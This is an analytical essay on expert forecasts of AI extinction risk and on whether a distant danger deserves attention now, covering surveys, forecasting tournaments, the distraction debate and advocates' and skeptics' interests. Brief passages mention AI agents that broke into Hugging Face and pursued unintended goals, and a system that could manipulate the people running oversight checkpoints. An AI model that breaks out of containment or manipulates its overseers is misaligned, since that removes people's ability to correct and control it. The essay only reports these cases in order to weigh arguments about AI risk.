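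Portfolio reports that the median on the general question doubled to 10% in the December 2024 wave, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. A modest change in opinion was enough to double the median, because people tend to answer in round numbers and in 2023 at least 41% of respondents to each version had already given 10% or more. Across all three versions in 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

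A skeptic can find support in the same survey. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. About 55% of those asked attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Yet 70% wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority. Many respondents must therefore think that the public worries for the wrong reasons but that some of the worry is justified.

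The 2009 panel had doubted the intelligence explosion, but the median respondent gave the argument for it about an even chance of being broadly correct. However, the median estimate of the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions was only 10% within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and 60% within thirty. These medians have hardly changed since 2016.

### Criticism of the survey, and the reply

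Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers and other critics, some of whom suspect that AI Impacts' funding from organizations that promote effective altruism influenced its questions. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. In *FAQ*, an October 2025 defense of the method, she adds that this kind of work is easy to fund, so her group has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. This makes deliberate distortion unlikely, but people who already share their funders' outlook may still think of some questions and not others, so the questions themselves need checking.

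Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that some of them told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, so almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion. His objection applies to the question about long-run effects but not to the three about extinction, which all produced higher means. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. His complaint is harder to answer, because two people who both say 5% may have quite different events in mind, and neither had to give a reason.

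Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, noted that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. She also guessed that busy senior people ignore such invitations, as she had, which would leave a more junior sample. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) supports her guess, reporting that people who answered a separate 2019 survey had published less influential work than those who did not.

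Grace's best evidence addresses the suspicion that worried researchers were more likely to respond. Among respondents who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, the median was also 5%. About 95% of people who began the survey finished it, so few can have quit because they disliked the questions about extinction. People who had studied in Asia were less likely to respond, and they tended to expect AI sooner and think it riskier. Their underrepresentation would make the published figures too low.

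This is a good defense of the median among people who replied, but 85% did not reply. Half of 15% is 7.5%, so without any assumption about the others, the survey shows only that about one in thirteen of the researchers contacted gave 5% or more. The true share is almost certainly much higher, since the invitation didn't mention risk. Still, a careful speaker will say "half of the researchers who responded" rather than "half of AI researchers".

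### Specialists against superforecasters

Knowing a lot about AI doesn't make someone a good forecaster. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make better predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included both superforecasters, who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, and specialists in AI and other sources of danger. They made forecasts, argued about them in teams for months, and had a financial incentive to give reasons that others found persuasive.

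| Forecast for 2100 | AI specialists, median | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The specialists' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', and long debate did little to narrow the gap. Quoting only one group's estimate therefore misrepresents the tournament. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), for instance, gives the tournament's estimate as near 3%.

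The superforecasters had a record of accuracy, though on questions that resolved within a few years. The specialists knew more about AI, but people who already fear AI are more likely to specialize in its risks. Forecasts for 2100 could not yet be checked, so the institute later scored the shorter-term forecasts that had come due.

One of them asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, with a median date of 2035, while the specialists had given it an 8.6% chance, with a median date of 2030. The result also came over a decade ahead of a 2021 forecast on the public forecasting website Metaculus, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares,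 2026).

Both groups were badly wrong, but the specialists gave the actual outcome 3.7 times as much probability. That likelihood ratio is modest evidence that they understood the pace of progress better. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because a person can foresee a gold medal and still be wrong about what powerful AI will do to people. Over all the questions scored so far, including those on other subjects, neither group was significantly more accurate. Participants who expected more danger did not forecast better or worse than the rest. Similarly, Epoch AI found that among people who predicted AI results for 2025, those who expected AGI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

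### The 2026 panel and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and strong forecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the wave that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with AGI defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

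The "if" is easy to overlook, but an expert who gave both median answers would put only a 40% chance on AGI by 2050. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That gives an advocate reason to distrust the date, but not to replace it with a preferred one.

Opinions also vary widely around the median. When the institute asked experts in 2025 how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040, a quarter said 81% and another quarter said only 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

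The panel has also had problems with wording. Another question offered scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* objected that people had to choose among only three. The institute had also asked what share of panelists would later pick each scenario, but reported the answers as probabilities. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. A panelist certain that exactly 23% of colleagues would choose rapid progress would give that answer, yet see almost no chance of rapid progress winning a majority. The institute corrected its report after the criticism, as a comment under *Introducing LEAP* notes.

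In late July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. For much of 2024 they had expected weakly general AI in 2026 or 2027, so that forecast moved later while models were improving quickly. The shift gives some support to the timing objection, but the questions' criteria may partly explain it. The weaker system has to play an old Atari game as well as pass a kind of Turing test, and the fuller one has to assemble a model car. Forecasters can become more impressed with AI and still doubt that anyone will soon build and test a single system that meets all the criteria.

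Definitions matter at least as much in surveys about danger. In the study that IDM reported, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant at least a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion, so the finding, though serious for regulators, isn't evidence about extinction.

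The most recent poll is also the weakest. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Cybernews questioned 103 people who had worked on AI papers. About 22% said that AGI already exists, another 44% expected it within five years, and 4% thought it impossible. But 52% said that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have believed both that a breakthrough is necessary and that AGI already exists or is at most five years away. A researcher can evidently accept Newport's point about missing innovations without concluding that AGI is far away.

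### Which claims about the experts hold up

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "Experts agree that AI threatens human survival." | False. Most respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes more likely than bad, and superforecasters put extinction by 2100 well below 1%. |
| "Experts aren't worried." | False. In every AI Impacts wave that asked about extinction or severe disempowerment, the median was at least 5%. |
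| "Experts expect superhuman AI by 2042." | Misleading. The figure is an average for machines that do every task, and the date for every occupation was 2098. |
| "About half of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment." | True of the answers from December 2024. |
| "Experts disagree, and many give substantial odds." | True, and the safest short summary. |

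The last claim is enough to answer both someone who says that no serious researcher takes the danger seriously and an advocate who presents the matter as settled. Experiments on the public have tested whether hearing the claim changes anyone's mind.

A percentage doesn't show the respondent's reasons, however. Someone who wrote 5% might have been thinking of a machine that nobody can switch off or of a government that no longer needs its citizens, and someone who wrote zero might have thought superhuman AI was impossible or easy to control. Tick-box surveys can't distinguish these views, but interviews can. One survey of 111 AI experts asked which of the arguments they knew.

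## Whether a distant danger deserves attention now

The timing objection is that superhuman AI is far away, so people can ignore it for now. Surveys and past predictions are relevant to the forecast. The conclusion needs its own test, because it could be wrong even if the median expert is right and AGI doesn't arrive until about 2050.

### Overpopulation on Mars and an asteroid in 2069

Andrew Ng gave the best-known version of the objection in 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said people might be dying of pollution there in a few hundred years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now." He also thought human-level AI would need very different methods, because translation programs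 had been trained on far more English and Chinese than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet still translated much worse than people.

Stuart Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) that the right time to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. Russell also rejected the comparison with worrying about overpopulation on Mars, because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, while companies spend enormous sums on making AI more capable. He thought a fairer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

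The asteroid analogy is a good answer to anyone who thinks we can ignore a danger just because it is decades away. It doesn't address Ng's other claim, that he didn't know how to work on the problem productively. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, and engineers know roughly what deflecting one would involve. If nobody could do anything useful about superhuman AI yet, that would be a reason to wait even if it were only 20 years away.

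The asteroid is also certain to arrive, while superhuman AI may never exist or be dangerous. Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggests the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about one in 10 million, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk to the whole species. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, spread evenly over the years, is nearly 500 times that limit each year. This is a good reason to give the danger some attention, but it doesn't determine how much, or whether work done today would help.

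### An example of lead time

Suppose, as an invented example, that superhuman AI has a 25% chance of arriving within 15 years and a 50% chance of arriving within 25, and that adequate preparation takes 15 years. If people start now, they will finish in year 15, with a 25% chance that the AI arrives first. If they wait ten years, they will finish in year 25, and that chance rises to 50%. The additional 25 percentage points are the chance that the AI arrives between years 15 and 25, when people would be ready only if they had started early.

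How much the delay matters depends on the stakes and the forecast. If arriving unprepared leads to disaster one time in ten, waiting adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of disaster. If the chance of arrival is only 1% within 15 years and 2% within 25, waiting adds 0.1 points at the same odds of disaster. Someone who is sure that superhuman AI is centuries away can therefore wait, but Ng wasn't sure. He told Splinter that he didn't know when evil AI might arrive, and that it might be hundreds or thousands of years away.

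The 15-year figure is invented, but some preparation does take that long. Bengio points out that laws, regulators and treaties can take years or decades to put in place.

Waiting would still be safe if a clear warning came early enough. In the argument that Swoboda and colleagues call Checkpoints for Intervention, people will have many chances to stop. They could stop before building a superintelligent system, before automating the economy that supplies it and perhaps before giving it access to weapons, and they could switch it off if it became a threat. Swoboda and colleagues reply that the later checkpoints are unreliable, because the system could manipulate the people in charge of them. People would also need enough warning to finish preparing. Bengio recalls that before ChatGPT, most AI researchers, including him, thought its abilities were decades away, so the field can't count on 15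 years' notice.

### When waiting is better

The example would come out differently if waiting ten years let engineers examine something close to the real system, and this cut the preparation from 15 years to 5. Both plans would then finish in year 15, so starting early would gain nothing and would probably cost more.

It is hard to know long in advance which research will turn out to matter, a problem the philosopher Toby Ord called nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Someone who spent a decade making self-improving AI safer might find that she had worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that other researchers would have solved it anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. Suppose he was right, and that superhuman AI has a 15% chance of arriving within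 ten years. An hour of research ten years from now has an 85% chance of being in time, in which case it is worth more than ten hours of research today. On average, then, an hour of research in ten years is worth more than eight hours now.

Ord reached the opposite conclusion about work that stays useful when plans change, such as finding out which risks are real, training people and gaining political influence. He thought an hour of such work could be worth ten times as much if done early. He also noted that some research has stages that must happen one after another, though he was unsure how many years of head start that justified. When he wrote, experts in one survey gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040, then 26 years away. Twelve of those years have passed, so on that forecast there is much less reason to put off specific research.

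A simple model makes the trade-off explicit. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared an extra hour of safety work for two cases, AI arriving within 20 years (S) and AI arriving in the 50 years after that (L). The ratio of their values is

v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)]

where p is the chance of each case, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total work that people will eventually do on it. The last ratio is there because extra work brings diminishing returns, and a late arrival leaves more time for other people to work on the problem. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Work on early arrival was therefore about three times as valuable, even though they thought early arrival less than a quarter as likely.

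In Cotton-Barratt's second model, work done today also attracts more work later, and the same group's estimates give a ratio of about 1.5 to one in favor of preparing for late arrival. Only five to eight people gave each estimate, and their answers differed widely. Using the lowest and highest answers for n and r changes the first model's result from 3.3 to 0.15 or 20. The models give a good reason not to dismiss a possibility just because it is the less likely one, but they can't tell us how to divide a budget.

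### Whether anyone can work on it yet

Michael Littman's comparison with designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars was fair to some of the safety research of 2015, when researchers had to imagine the systems they wanted to make safe. Today they have agents that misbehave, such as those that broke into Hugging Face. Keeping agents contained and noticing when they pursue something their developers didn't intend have become practical problems, and researchers can test proposed solutions on systems that have these problems. Bengio argues that nobody has a satisfactory method for controlling even current general-purpose systems. If he is right, there is useful work to do now, however far off superhuman AI is.

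Nobody can yet measure how much of this work will carry over. If Newport and LeCun are right that language models are the wrong path, safeguards designed for language models may not suit whatever replaces them. Doubt about present methods therefore strengthens the claim that it is too early to work on safety. If present methods do lead to superhuman AI, more of the work should carry over, but superhuman AI is also more likely to arrive soon.

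Supervision also becomes harder once a system is better than its supervisors. Today an expert can usually read the code an agent writes and find what is wrong with it. A superhuman system could produce work that no human can check, and a method that succeeds with weaker models might then fail. Researchers can imitate the problem by having people supervise a model that knows more than they do about some subject, but they can't be sure that the imitation is close enough. Because AI systems already exist, the question now is more whether methods that work on them will work on far more capable ones than how to make a technology safe before anyone has built it.

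Rules and institutions depend less on the details of the machine than technical research does. A duty to report serious incidents, for instance, would apply to any system that caused one. So a legislator can accept that much of the technical research is premature and still have a reason to start drafting laws.

### The charge of distraction

Even useful early work takes attention from something else. Ng told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that hype about evil AI was being used to whitewash a more serious issue, the loss of jobs. O'Shaughnessy (2023) makes this case best, in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*. He argues that policymakers could in theory deal with both present and future risks, but have limited attention, money and political capital. His main example is the voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with AI developers in 2023.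 They applied only to models more powerful than any that existed, so the companies had to promise little about the reliability of the products they were selling. He adds that treating AI as a matter of national security moves decisions to forums that exclude civil rights groups.

According to the Distraction Argument, talk about existential risk has four effects. For each one, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

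| Supposed effect of the talk | Swoboda and colleagues' reply |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI nearly octupled to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. |
| Technology executives dominate policy debate | Executives are powerful in many industries, and they usually play risks down. |
| Companies steer discussion toward future risks | There is little evidence of this. Google's chief executive publicly called biased and inaccurate images from its own AI "unacceptable". |
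| Politicians aim their bills at future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. |

They add that even if the talk had all four effects, it would not have to distract anyone, because the total amount of attention is not always fixed and one regulation can reduce both kinds of risk. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, but accept that some distraction is possible. For example, someone worried about bias might spend money on cleaning training data, which someone worried about extinction might think ineffective.

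This is a fair verdict on the claim that talk of extinction generally crowds out everything else, but the evidence is mostly examples, and some are weak. California's legislature had already spent time on the bill that the governor vetoed. Swoboda and colleagues also note that public interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown, but it might have grown more without the warnings. O'Shaughnessy's White House example points the other way, and a few cases on each side can't show which is typical.

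Bengio says people have asked him to stop discussing catastrophic risks because the subject draws attention away from AI's present harms. He answers that nobody asks climate campaigners to keep quiet so that child labor gets more attention, and that people worried about either kind of AI risk should want public oversight. Both groups could support many of the same laws, but they would still have to choose between projects when a grant covers only one.

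Swoboda and colleagues also reconstruct an argument that would avoid the conflict. If AI can cause a disaster only through human recklessness or error, then reducing those failings, which is worth doing anyway, would deal with the distant danger too. They reply that people may have to study the worst cases to find out which failings matter most.

### Three experiments on distraction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, run in 2024, that tested whether warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms. They had 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

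Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how much the headlines about AI as a threat to humanity changed the average rating.

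| Rating | Study 1 or 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After correction for the large number of hypotheses, only three figures were statistically significant, the two in the first row and the 0.18 in the second. The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but there was no consistent sign that they made people take present harms less seriously. Only the fall of 0.42 in the second study supports the charge of distraction, and it narrowly missed significance, with a corrected p-value of 0.051 against the usual threshold of 0.05. The fall disappeared in the third study, which was larger and had each participant rate every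 harm instead of one of each kind.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary people forget about bias or job losses. But they measured reactions to a single reading, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. Participants also rated each kind of harm separately, so they could rate both as serious without choosing between them, whereas a legislative committee has to divide limited hearing time.

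Some readers have overstated the result. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites it as showing that the claim of distraction "simply is not true." Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanize AI, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question. Answering it would take records of hearings, grants and enforcement from before and after warnings became common, preferably from several countries where the warnings differed in prominence.

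### Shorter forecasts and the risk of naming a year

Few forecasters now expect to wait hundreds of years, which removes the easiest argument for the timing objection. But even advocates are still very uncertain about the dates. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) recommends planning for a wide range of dates. Ord uses Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast as an example because Kokotajlo is known for expecting AI to transform the world soon. In the spring of 2026, Kokotajlo put the chance of that transformation at 28% during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after, and 24% later. His team has since moved its dates closer. Ord told Wiblin (2026) in July that AGI could easily be more than a decade away.

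Shorter forecasts strengthen the case for only some kinds of preparation. In the invented example, suppose the chance of arrival rises to 50% within 15 years and 70% within 25. The 15-year plan then has an even chance of finishing too late if it starts today, and waiting ten years adds 20 percentage points to that chance, down from 25 under the earlier forecast. A near date favors measures that work quickly, such as better containment or a pause in development. The case for a treaty or a new generation of safety researchers depends on a good chance that superhuman AI will take longer.

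A skeptic can still reasonably argue that a particular project is premature, or that the money would do more good elsewhere, and an advocate has to answer these objections project by project. But they justify ignoring the danger altogether only if the skeptic is confident both that superhuman AI is far off and that later preparation will be quick enough.

Advocates weaken their case when they rest it on a near date. Saying that people must act because superhuman AI will arrive in 2028 implies that they could relax if it were coming in 2050. The argument then depends on the year, which is among the hardest parts of the case to prove, and people will trust the advocate less if superhuman AI doesn't arrive by then. Cotton-Barratt warned in 2015 that too much confidence in early arrival could "look silly" when nothing happened, and make it harder to get attention for the more likely case that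 it arrives later.

A reader of Ord's essay raised the same worry about the title of *AI 2027*. Another reader replied that it can be prudent to warn people about a serious danger that may come sooner than they expect, even if it probably won't. An advocate can do that without naming a single year, for example by saying there is a 25% chance the danger arrives within 15 years.

Ord suggested telling the public that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This is better than giving a single date, but its accuracy depends on who counts as a leading forecaster, since the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a later date.

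## Who is speaking, and what their interests show

Advocates who quote leading forecasters can expect to be asked who pays those forecasters and what they stand to gain. Much of this is public, but it is harder to find out whether the money changed what anyone said, and critics on both sides often don't check.

### Warnings as advertising

Seymour calls the warnings from Coxon and Hubinger "criti-hype", a term coined in 2021 by Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech. Vinsel complained that some critics of technology keep a company's picture of extraordinary change but replace the promised benefits with dangers, "as if they take press releases from startups and cover them with hellscapes" (quoted in Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*). He was mainly criticizing journalists and academics, some of whom won grants to study one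 fashionable technology after another. In 2024, according to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he objected that academics publicly deplore the harms of technology but study inventions too new to have caused any.

Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the term to talk of extinction. Vinsel's typical critic is duped into repeating a company's claims, but Vice's title implies that companies spread the fear on purpose. Vinsel's milder charge doesn't fit the best-known early advocates, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, who were writing about superintelligence years before OpenAI existed and so can't have been repeating its claims. Executives could still be spreading fear on purpose.

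O'Sullivan makes that charge at length in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine *Noema*. He argues that companies warn of extinction to look like humanity's indispensable guardians, and that this story helps justify valuations that their earnings don't. He calls Anthropic's promises of safety "elaborate safety theatre".

O'Sullivan's best evidence is what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, because it doubted his candor. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman soon returned as chief executive. O'Sullivan concludes that the company cared about profit and not about saving humanity. The episode shows that the board could not control the company once investors and staff opposed it. But an employee who feared superhuman AI might also have wanted Altman back, for example to keep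 the whole team from moving to Microsoft. The dispute also wasn't openly about extinction, so it is weak evidence of whether Altman believes his own warnings.

### Rules for machines that don't exist yet

There is better evidence that companies have tried to shape regulation. When Altman testified to Congress in 2023, he proposed licenses for advanced AI, but said they were "not for what these models are capable of today". O'Shaughnessy points out that this let him avoid hard questions about privacy and copyright, and that licenses would make it difficult for small companies and open-source developers to compete. A month later, *TIME* published documents in which OpenAI had told European officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. In 2024, OpenAI opposed the California bill on catastrophic risk that the governor vetoed.

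These documents show a company that asks for regulation in general but resists particular rules that would bind it soon. They don't show that it invented the danger to get the rules it wanted, since a company that sincerely feared superhuman AI would also prefer rules that hurt its competitors more than itself. O'Shaughnessy's point about small companies is a good objection to licensing, because the costs would be the same whatever Altman's motives were.

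### Who pays the advocates

Many advocates work for nonprofits, and a few donors fund a large share of that work. Open Philanthropy, which distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and has close ties to effective altruism, gave the Horizon Institute its first $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The institute places technology fellows in government offices. Open Philanthropy also helps fund the Tarbell Center, which pays the salaries of journalists who cover AI. The center's other funders include the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. The newspaper reviewed articles by the center's 2025 fellows and found that AI safety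 and regulation were among their most frequent subjects.

The grants and the wish for influence are both documented. O'Sullivan quotes Jason Matheny, a former head of a US intelligence research agency, describing how effective altruists could take government positions that are easy to get. Nobody has shown that the money changed anyone's conclusions. Reporters who apply for a fellowship on AI probably already want to write about AI safety, so the review would need to compare their articles with those of similar reporters who had no grant. It would also help to know whether donors stop paying people who reach conclusions the donors dislike.

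The donors' interests are mixed. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both invested in Anthropic in 2021. They gain if Anthropic prospers, but some of the groups they support want governments to stop the kind of development Anthropic does. A critic who says donors fund fear of AI to enrich themselves has to explain those grants.

Critics of the companies have donors too. Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford and MacArthur. That is more than Horizon's first grant, but the larger sum isn't a better reason to reject what Gebru says.

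### A movement with a creed

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the name TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including effective altruism and transhumanism, which aims to improve humans through technology. They argue that these movements made AGI a dominant goal in AI, and that the movements' values come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the resulting AI systems harm marginalized people and centralize power, while their builders use "the language of 'safety'" to evade accountability.

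Some of the history is well documented, because the movements share members, donors and favorite authors. But a belief with ugly origins can still be true. Some founders of modern statistics were committed eugenicists, and their methods still work. The ideology also doesn't explain who warns about AI. Torres has written that effective altruists and effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, have nearly identical visions of the future. If so, sharing that vision doesn't make someone pessimistic about AI.

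Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on ancestry and would be just as strong if effective altruists had never existed. They argue that engineers test a system against a specification, and AGI has none, so nobody can properly test whether it is safe. An advocate can fully accept this argument, since it is a reason to worry about building AGI.

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski also made the charge of religion in a talk, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He asks his audience to imagine visitors in strange robes who say that a UFO is coming in two years. Someone who takes the inside view examines their arguments and may find no flaw in them. Someone who takes the outside view notices the robes and the remote compound, and concludes that this is a cult. Cegłowski says that belief in superintelligence looks like a religion from the outside, with an all-powerful being,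 four separate routes to immortality, a demand to act now and a need for money.

The outside view is sensible for people who know that clever arguments can fool them. Cegłowski admits he is one of them, and says late-night radio shows about UFOs used to terrify him. He took the idea from an essay by Scott Alexander, who noticed that each book of crackpot history convinced him until he read the next. Alexander later helped write *AI 2027*, so he evidently did not think the lesson covered AI.

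Cegłowski's opening example also shows a weakness in judging a claim by the person who makes it. In 1945, before the first test of an atomic bomb, someone at Los Alamos asked whether it might set fire to the atmosphere. The question sounds as mad as anything Cegłowski's robed visitors might say, but the physicists did the calculation and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Dismissing the question because of the questioner's appearance would have given the right answer for a bad reason. Cegłowski anticipates this objection, replying that the laws of nuclear reactions were well understood, while AI risk was "completely inaccessible to experiment" with the technology of 2016. That was mostly fair then, but researchers now have misbehaving agents to test, so people have less need to judge the danger by how those who warn of it look or behave.

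### People who build AI and people who don't

O'Sullivan complains that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains no technical AI research and little about machine learning. He also complains that the people predicting superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it. Both complaints are true of the people he means, but if each is a reason for disbelief, almost nobody is left to give evidence, because people who build AI can be dismissed as self-interested and everyone else as ignorant.

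Experience building AI systems matters for some claims and not others. If an outsider says that a certain training method makes models deceptive, it is fair to ask whether he has tried it. But someone who has never trained a model can still check whether an argument from the existence of brains is valid, or whether a treaty would take ten years to negotiate. The charge of inexperience was also more accurate when the best-known advocates were philosophers and bloggers. They now include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the methods the companies use. O'Sullivan himself lectures in English and digital humanities, and this doesn't count against his account of what happened at OpenAI.

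### Skepticism as a political tool

Skeptics can have interests too. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), examined them in 2018. GCRI's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* explains that his model was the tobacco industry, which spent decades promoting doubt about the link between smoking and cancer. To make regulation seem premature, the companies only had to persuade people that the science was unsettled, not prove that cigarettes were safe. The fossil fuel industry later did the same with climate change. ExxonMobil's own scientists confirmed the science while the company's publicity cast doubt on it.

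Baum distinguished skepticism aimed at understanding a question from skepticism promoted for another purpose. In 2018 he found only hints of the second kind about superintelligence. Some AI researchers seemed to play superintelligence down because earlier hype had ended in disappointment and funding cuts. Leaders of large technology companies, including Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt of Alphabet, had dismissed fears about it, and one observer guessed that Zuckerberg wanted people to think of software as tame. Baum said this might be "just conjecture". He also cited a survey of 45 projects trying to build AGI, only two of which dismissed concerns about risk.

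The tobacco case includes good evidence of a motive. In 1969 an executive at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo, "Doubt is our product." No one has published anything comparable from an AI skeptic, or a memo in which an AI company calls fear its product. Baum studies catastrophes for a living, so he has an interest too, but he was careful to say which motives he could document.

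He was also right that companies might instead express concern about superintelligence. He suggested that they could do this to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their love of nature. This is nearly O'Sullivan's theory, but it came seven years earlier, from someone who takes the danger seriously.

Money now plays a larger part on the skeptical side than it did in 2018. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, had already compared believers in AI risk to a cult in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). His firm invests heavily in AI and would benefit directly from lighter rules. This financial interest is documented, but whether it motivates his opinion is still a guess.

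Unlike cigarette companies, which gained by denying that their product caused cancer, AI companies gain little by denying that superhuman AI is possible, because investors are paying them to build it. They profit most if people think it is possible, close and safe in their hands. The people with a commercial interest in saying that language models can't become superhuman are those selling an alternative. Yann LeCun has been in that position since he left Meta and started a company to build AI around world models. He was already arguing that language models lack world models before he had a financial stake in the claim, and the stake doesn't change how good the argument is.

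### What an interest does to a claim

A speaker's interests matter more when listeners have to rely on testimony than when they can check an argument for themselves. If Dario Amodei publishes the data behind a trend, his share in Anthropic doesn't affect whether the trend is real. If he says he has seen alarming results that he can't disclose, listeners have only his word, and his interest is a good reason to discount it. Argument and testimony are often mixed. For example, METR published its reasoning about Anthropic's faster progress, but readers have to trust METR and the company about the passages that Anthropic redacted.

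Interests can also affect which arguments people hear. A paid advocate may give three sound arguments for a conclusion and leave out one against it. The advocate's interest doesn't refute the arguments given, but it is a reason to look for any that were left out.

An invented example shows how large the discount should be. Suppose listeners think there is a 20% chance that a company's next AI system is seriously dangerous. In 1,000 such cases, the danger would be real in 200. The company's chief executive publicly warns of danger in 90% of the cases where it is real and in 60% of those where it isn't, because warnings attract attention. That makes 180 true warnings and 480 false ones, so a warning should raise listeners' estimate of the chance of danger from 20% to only 27%.

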